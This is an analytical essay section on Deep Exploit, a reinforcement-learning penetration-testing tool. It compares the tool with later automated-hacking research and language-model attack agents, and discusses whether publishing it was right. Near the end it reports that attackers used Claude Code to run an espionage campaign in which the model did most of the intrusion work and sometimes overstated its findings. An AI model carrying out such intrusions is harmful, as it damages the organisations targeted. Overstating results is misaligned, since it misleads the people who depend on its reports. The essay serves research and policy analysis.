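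A3C was also least useful in the plain scenario. It took 17.4 actions on average, against 17.5 for Penbox, an automated tool that follows a decision tree people wrote. Q-learning with an ordinary table took 12.4. When one A3C agent learned all three scenarios, its average in the plain one rose to 22.3.

A3C did much better when one step depended on another. In a scenario where the attacker had to intercept a password and then use it, A3C needed 6.5 actions, while Penbox needed 21.5. Becker and colleagues accept that, for plain exploitation, a list matching exploits to services could make reinforcement learning superfluous. This fits the view that Deep Exploit's network functions as a table. However, the payload-learning agent tested on Metasploitable was more accurate with a neural network than with a table, which is some evidence against that view.

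*Smart Security Audit* makes a stronger claim for its agent, AgentPen, which "is able to successfully penetrate hosts it has never interacted with before". According to 久野, the researchers gave AgentPen a few exploits and a simple environment, and it found a new sequence of attacks when they changed the settings partway through. This is adaptation, but a new host in such an experiment can be a new combination of parts the agent has already seen, while a tester's next client may be running a version or product that was never in the training.

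### The missing test

Checking whether Deep Exploit generalises would require training it on one group of servers and testing it on another. If both groups ran the same software, the tool could pass by memorising which exploits work. The test servers should therefore include software versions held back from training, some similar to the training versions and some not, and a few entirely new products. They should also include fully patched servers, to measure how many useless attacks the tool makes before it stops.

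The most important baseline is a version lookup that uses the same training attacks as the network. For each new service, it would pick the payload that had worked most often on the nearest known version. Choosing randomly among compatible payloads would show how much of the success was luck. Running Deep Exploit's brute force mode would show how many of the servers Metasploit could compromise at all.

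Suppose brute force breaks into 12 of 20 vulnerable services after several thousand attacks, while Deep Exploit breaks into nine with 30 attacks (invented figures). Deep Exploit has saved much effort, but if the lookup also breaks into nine with 30 attacks, the neural network has added nothing. The network would have to beat the lookup on the held-back versions to show that it had learned a pattern.

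The experiment would need repeated runs. *PentestChain* sets a minimum of ten trials per configuration for its own evaluation. Ten trials of four methods on 20 servers would make 800 runs. At sjcaldwell's two minutes per reset, the resets alone would take about 27 hours. The network should also be trained several times, because one good or bad training run could decide the result.

Valea and colleagues ran a similar but very small test with their 10 Hack The Box machines. As 久野 describes it, they trained a decision tree on part of the data, tested it on the rest, and rotated the parts until all the data had been used for testing. The tree picked the right exploit out of 20 in 33 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. This score doesn't show how well Deep Exploit performs, because a tree is much simpler than Deep Exploit's network and choosing an exploit is a different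 task from choosing a payload. Still, it would be sensible to publish this kind of figure for Deep Exploit alongside "minimum 1 attempt".

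## Deep Exploit in the debate about automated hacking

Two years before Takaesu released Deep Exploit, machines had already attacked one another in public. DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas in August 2016. Each team's machine had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, repair its own copies and attack its rivals' copies, all without human help. The organisers wrote the programs from scratch and modelled some of the flaws on famous ones, such as Heartbleed in widely used encryption software. Machines scored for keeping their programs running as well as for successful attacks, according to NCC Group, so a repair that broke a program was costly. Mayhem, a machine from the company ForAllSecure, won. (NCC Group gives the win to the team Shellphish, which came third.)

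These machines worked quite differently from Deep Exploit. Chris Gardner, who spoke at the AI Village in 2018, writes in his abstract that every team used a fuzzer to find bugs and symbolic execution to turn them into exploits. A fuzzer sends a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watches for crashes. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, like x in algebra, and works out which values would lead the program down a particular path. Suppose a program reaches a faulty routine only when one 32-bit number is three times another. Random inputs would meet this condition about once in four billion attempts, but symbolic execution can solve the equation. Symbolic execution is slow on large programs, so the fuzzer has to do much of the searching.

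Machine learning played a bigger part in DeepHack, which Dan Petro and Ben Morris of the security consultancy Bishop Fox showed at DEF CON 25 in July 2017. *Weaponizing Machine Learning* (Petro and Morris, 2017) describes a neural network that learns by trial and error to break into web applications without prior knowledge of them. It focused on SQL injection, in which a website passes an attacker's input to its database as a command. According to NCC Group, however, the pair started the network off with known data and warned that good labelled examples were the key to the problem, so "no prior knowledge" applied to the target and not to the training. Petro and Morris also guaranteed, tongue in cheek, that within a year their audience would be either writing such tools or "desperately attempting to defend against them".

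Deep Exploit shared the AI Village programme with CALDERA, a free tool from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE. Andy Applebaum, who presented it, complained that many automated testing tools still needed staff to manage them or couldn't run a test from end to end. His answer was automated planning, one of the older branches of AI. Engineers write down what each technique requires and achieves, and the planner searches for a chain of techniques that leads to the goal. If one technique yields a password and another needs a password to reach a second machine, the planner can connect them without having tried either. Deep Exploit's fixed loop can't do this. But if a description is wrong, the planner will keep making the same bad plan until somebody corrects the description.

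| System | What it automated | How it chose its actions | Could it find unknown flaws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Grand Challenge machines | Finding, exploiting and repairing flaws | Fuzzing and symbolic execution | Yes, in programs written for the contest |
| DeepHack | Attacks on website databases | Neural network | Yes, of one type |
| CALDERA | Chains of known techniques | Planning from written descriptions | No |
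| Deep Exploit | Scanning, attacking, spreading and reporting | Scripts, with a neural network for payloads | No |

Researchers outside computer security were also becoming interested in automated hacking. In February 2018, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They expected AI to make attacks cheaper by doing work that had required skilled people, so that more attackers could reach more targets. They also urged researchers to think about misuse before publishing. Takaesu released Deep Exploit's code about three months later.

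### What reviewers made of it

Michael Kissner, who wrote *Hacking Neural Networks*, was the most enthusiastic about Deep Exploit. In November 2019 he called it "probably the most interesting use of deep learning in offensive security so far". He liked its use of reinforcement learning. He reports no test of the tool, so he was judging the idea, and comparing it with few competitors.

In Project Ava, NCC Group investigated whether machine learning could help its consultants test web applications. It found no complete working system and concluded in June 2019 that the scanners on sale "do not yet offer a strong solution". The project's review of earlier systems covers SAIVS and DeepHack but doesn't name Deep Exploit, even though its references link to the repository that contains the tool. The review may have omitted Deep Exploit because the tool mostly attacks known flaws in server software,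 while Project Ava was looking for common types of flaw in clients' own websites.

The company also set aside the Cyber Grand Challenge, partly because clients don't expect an ordinary web test to uncover completely new flaws. By that standard, Deep Exploit's reliance on known exploits is less of a weakness than it seems.

Two policy reports from November 2020 discuss Deep Exploit by name. Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues (2020) assessed machine learning in *Automating Cyber Attacks*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They write that reinforcement learning lets Deep Exploit attack a vulnerable server "on the first try". Takaesu had given one attempt as the minimum, so they present his best case as the tool's normal performance.

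Their wider argument doesn't depend on that sentence. Buchanan and colleagues thought machine learning was overhyped in hacking because ordinary automation already gave most attackers what they wanted. NotPetya, a Russian attack of 2017, did billions of dollars of damage with a known flaw and a common tool for stealing passwords. Attackers also have trouble getting training data. To learn what normal traffic looks like on a company's network, they would first have to break in, and by then they might not need the learning. (Deep Exploit avoids this problem by training on practice servers.)

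They still rated reinforcement learning as the most promising technique in the longer term. Its main limitation was that choosing well gets harder as the number of machines and exploits grows. One proposal was to have one learner choose the target and another choose the exploit. In a hypothetical case with 50 machines and 1,000 exploits, a single learner with an output for every combination would need 50,000 outputs, while the two learners would need 50 and 1,000.

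Buchanan and colleagues also thought it unwise to rule out a usable reinforcement learning system for attackers within a few years, because progress in games had been so fast. Observers had expected AI to take five years to master the video game StarCraft II, but DeepMind's program reached grandmaster level 18 months later. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to hacking than to games, however, because real servers are slow to reset and don't provide a score.

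The other report, *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, came from the security company Trend Micro, the European police agency Europol and the UN crime research institute UNICRI, and is dated 19 November (UNICRI, 2020). It describes Deep Exploit as capable of fully automating a penetration test. It also warns that such attacks are difficult to detect, although a well-configured firewall can help.

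The warning comes without evidence and seems doubtful. It follows a discussion of DeepLocker, an IBM demonstration that used a neural network to hide which computer its malware was meant to attack. Deep Exploit, by contrast, openly scans a server's ports and then launches a series of well-known exploits. Security software commonly watches for both.

### Should Takaesu have published it?

The AI Village panel "(Responsible?) Offensive Machine Learning" discussed what ethical limits should apply to building tools like Deep Exploit. A few months earlier, security specialists had argued over AutoSploit, which combined Metasploit with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Richard Bejtlich, a well-known security writer, objected that there was no legitimate reason to put mass attacks on public systems within reach of unskilled people.

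Deep Exploit raises a milder version of that worry. Its user has to supply a target address, and it doesn't search the internet for victims, but it makes choices that used to require experience. Buchanan and colleagues noted that ready-made attack kits had made hacking possible for people with limited skills, and they expected machine learning tools to do the same.

They also tell the story of Mimikatz, which poses a problem for both sides. In 2011 a French IT manager realised that an attacker could recover passwords from the memory of one Windows machine and use them on others. Microsoft did nothing when it first heard of the weakness. His tool, Mimikatz, automated the attack and became one of the programs attackers use most. Microsoft later let users turn off the feature that stored the passwords, but an attacker with full control of the machine could turn it back on.

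The best argument for publishing Deep Exploit is that it added little to what attackers already had. All its exploits came from Metasploit, which anyone could download and which had its own automatic exploit feature. The tool could also help testers, who were short of skilled staff. Publication let other researchers run and change the code, which is how Chen and colleagues discovered that its training could fail to converge.

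Another AI Village talk supports a broader case for this kind of research. Ivan Torroledo thought there was a "startling lack of research" on how criminals might use machine learning, so his team built DeepPhish, which learned from real attackers' phishing addresses and generated new ones. In the experiment, one attacker's success rate at evading detection rose from 0.69 to 20.9 per cent. Defenders would want to know that before attackers did, which is a good reason to do the research and publish the result, but it doesn't settle whether to publish the working program as well.

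Neither of the 2020 policy reports describes a crime committed with Deep Exploit. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol found one user of the darknet forum Torum asking how to use the tool and connect it to Metasploit. Deep Exploit can't attack anything without that connection, so the user had probably made little progress.

The same researchers searched VirusTotal, a large collection of suspicious files, for malware containing traces of TensorFlow and two other machine learning packages. They found none, nor any malware that contacted commercial AI services. This is evidence about malware but not about Deep Exploit, because Deep Exploit's neural network stays on the attacker's own computer. The victim would find an ordinary Metasploit payload, with no sign of what had chosen it, so a crime committed with Deep Exploit could have gone unrecorded.

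Criminals were willing to pay for machine learning when it solved a problem for them. The researchers found sellers renting out XEvil, which uses a neural network to solve the picture puzzles websites use to block bots, for 4,000 roubles (about $54) a week. They report no similar market for Deep Exploit. This fits the argument that ordinary tools already met most attackers' needs, and suggests that releasing Deep Exploit did little harm.

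### Shennina and Raijū

Shennina, the 2019 contest entry based on Deep Exploit's concept, trains on live targets to learn which exploits are reliable, then recommends exploits for the services it finds. Ahmed and Farah added features that Deep Exploit lacks, such as detecting decoy servers and simulating ransomware. They also added a mode that uses rules of thumb to recommend exploits.

In the documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *shennina* (2022), the tool's two developers write that the problem "should be solved by a hash tree", a structure for looking things up quickly. They used AI because the contest required it. This is their opinion and not a measurement, but they had built a system for the same job as Deep Exploit.

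Academic researchers took more interest in what happens after the first break-in. *Automating Privilege Escalation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kujanpää, Victor and Ilin, 2021), which cites Deep Exploit, is about gaining higher privileges on Windows machines. Much other work moved to simulators such as Microsoft's CyberBattleSim. This made experiments easier to repeat, as *PentestChain* notes, but less like attacks on real servers.

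*Raijū* (Pham, Do Hoang and colleagues, 2023) kept Metasploit and real machines. Its agent starts on a compromised machine and chooses among 99 Metasploit modules: 95 for gaining higher privileges, two for collecting scrambled passwords and two for spreading to other machines. Resetting real servers makes training slow, so the researchers recorded the results of attacks in files and trained the agent on the recordings. Using A2C, a close relative of Deep Exploit's A3C, the agent then completed 2,000 training episodes in 40 minutes.

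Pham and colleagues report that their agents succeeded more than 84 per cent of the time in fewer than 55 steps. They also tested an agent that chose at random, a comparison nobody has published for Deep Exploit. With up to 200 actions per test, the random agent gained higher privileges every time in two of the four test environments. This is less surprising than it sounds. If only one of the 99 modules works, the chance that 200 random choices include it is

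1 − (98/99)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

and with two working modules it is about 0.98. For this task, the main benefit of learning was speed. In the other two environments, the random agent needed roughly five times as many steps as A2C. A2C was also clearly better at collecting passwords and spreading to every neighbouring machine, while PPO, the other learning method they tried, did little better than chance at either.

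More training could make the agent worse. After 2,000 episodes, A2C reached all the neighbouring machines in over 70 of 100 tests, but after 8,000 it did so in none. Anyone who trains such a tool would need to keep testing it during training and know when to stop.

Pham and colleagues mention Deep Exploit as earlier work and write that it needs further modification to function optimally. They compare Raijū with two other projects only by listing features, and they do not report running Deep Exploit.

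### Language-model agents

In 2020, Buchanan and colleagues discussed OpenAI's language model GPT-3 mainly as a way to write convincing phishing emails. They saw reinforcement learning as the technique that might eventually replace human hackers, but language models have since taken on much of the hackers' work.

Deep Exploit's network selects from a fixed list of payloads. A language model produces text, so it can write a command that nobody listed in advance, read the error message and try something else. Unlike Deep Exploit's network, it can search for a web application that isn't in the default folder. It can also write a new program when no existing tool fits.

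Li, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) found in *APT-Agent* that language models often invent Metasploit modules with plausible names. Deep Exploit can't do this, because all its options come from Metasploit. The language models also forget what they have tried and repeat it.

APT-Agent works in a loop. One part chooses the next stage of the test, another writes a command, and a third marks the result as a success or failure and briefly summarizes the output. The program keeps a short log of each command and whether it worked, so that the model doesn't repeat itself. The log omits the full output because including it distracted the model and cost more to process.

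To deal with invented names, the program compares the last part of the name with a list of 3,253 real modules and substitutes the closest match. It measures similarity as

similarity = 1 − d / L

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one name into the other, and L is the length of the longer name. "scan_user" and "scan_users" differ by one character out of ten, so their similarity is 0.9. The closest name may still belong to the wrong module, since similar spelling doesn't guarantee a similar purpose. It is also a partial return to Deep Exploit's approach, with a fixed list limiting which modules the model can run.

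Li and colleagues tested the agent on seven services on Metasploitable2, where it succeeded in 84.29 per cent of attempts. Two earlier language-model systems, Script Kiddie and PentestGPT, succeeded in 48.57 and 18.57 per cent. These figures are consistent with 59, 34 and 13 successes out of 70. The agent did not need training on the server first, which is an advantage over Deep Exploit. However, instructions for attacking Metasploitable2 have been public for years, and the language model may well have learned from them. The result is therefore weak evidence that the agent could handle an unfamiliar server.

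Like Takaesu, Li and colleagues have put their code online. The argument that Deep Exploit added little to Metasploit is harder to apply to a program that can diagnose a failed attack and adapt, because those abilities are much of what an unskilled attacker lacks.

Real attackers have already used a language model in this way. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about an operation it had detected that September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Their other software was mostly ordinary, publicly available testing tools.

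Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, including examining systems, writing attack code and sorting through stolen data. People chose the targets and stepped in at about four to six important points in each attack, for example to approve the move from gathering information to breaking in. They also had to check the results, because the model's output sometimes overstated its findings or included login details that didn't work.

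Deep Exploit requires less human approval than that. It can run unattended because its choices are limited. It never has to identify which stolen file matters or write a new tool when the existing ones fail.
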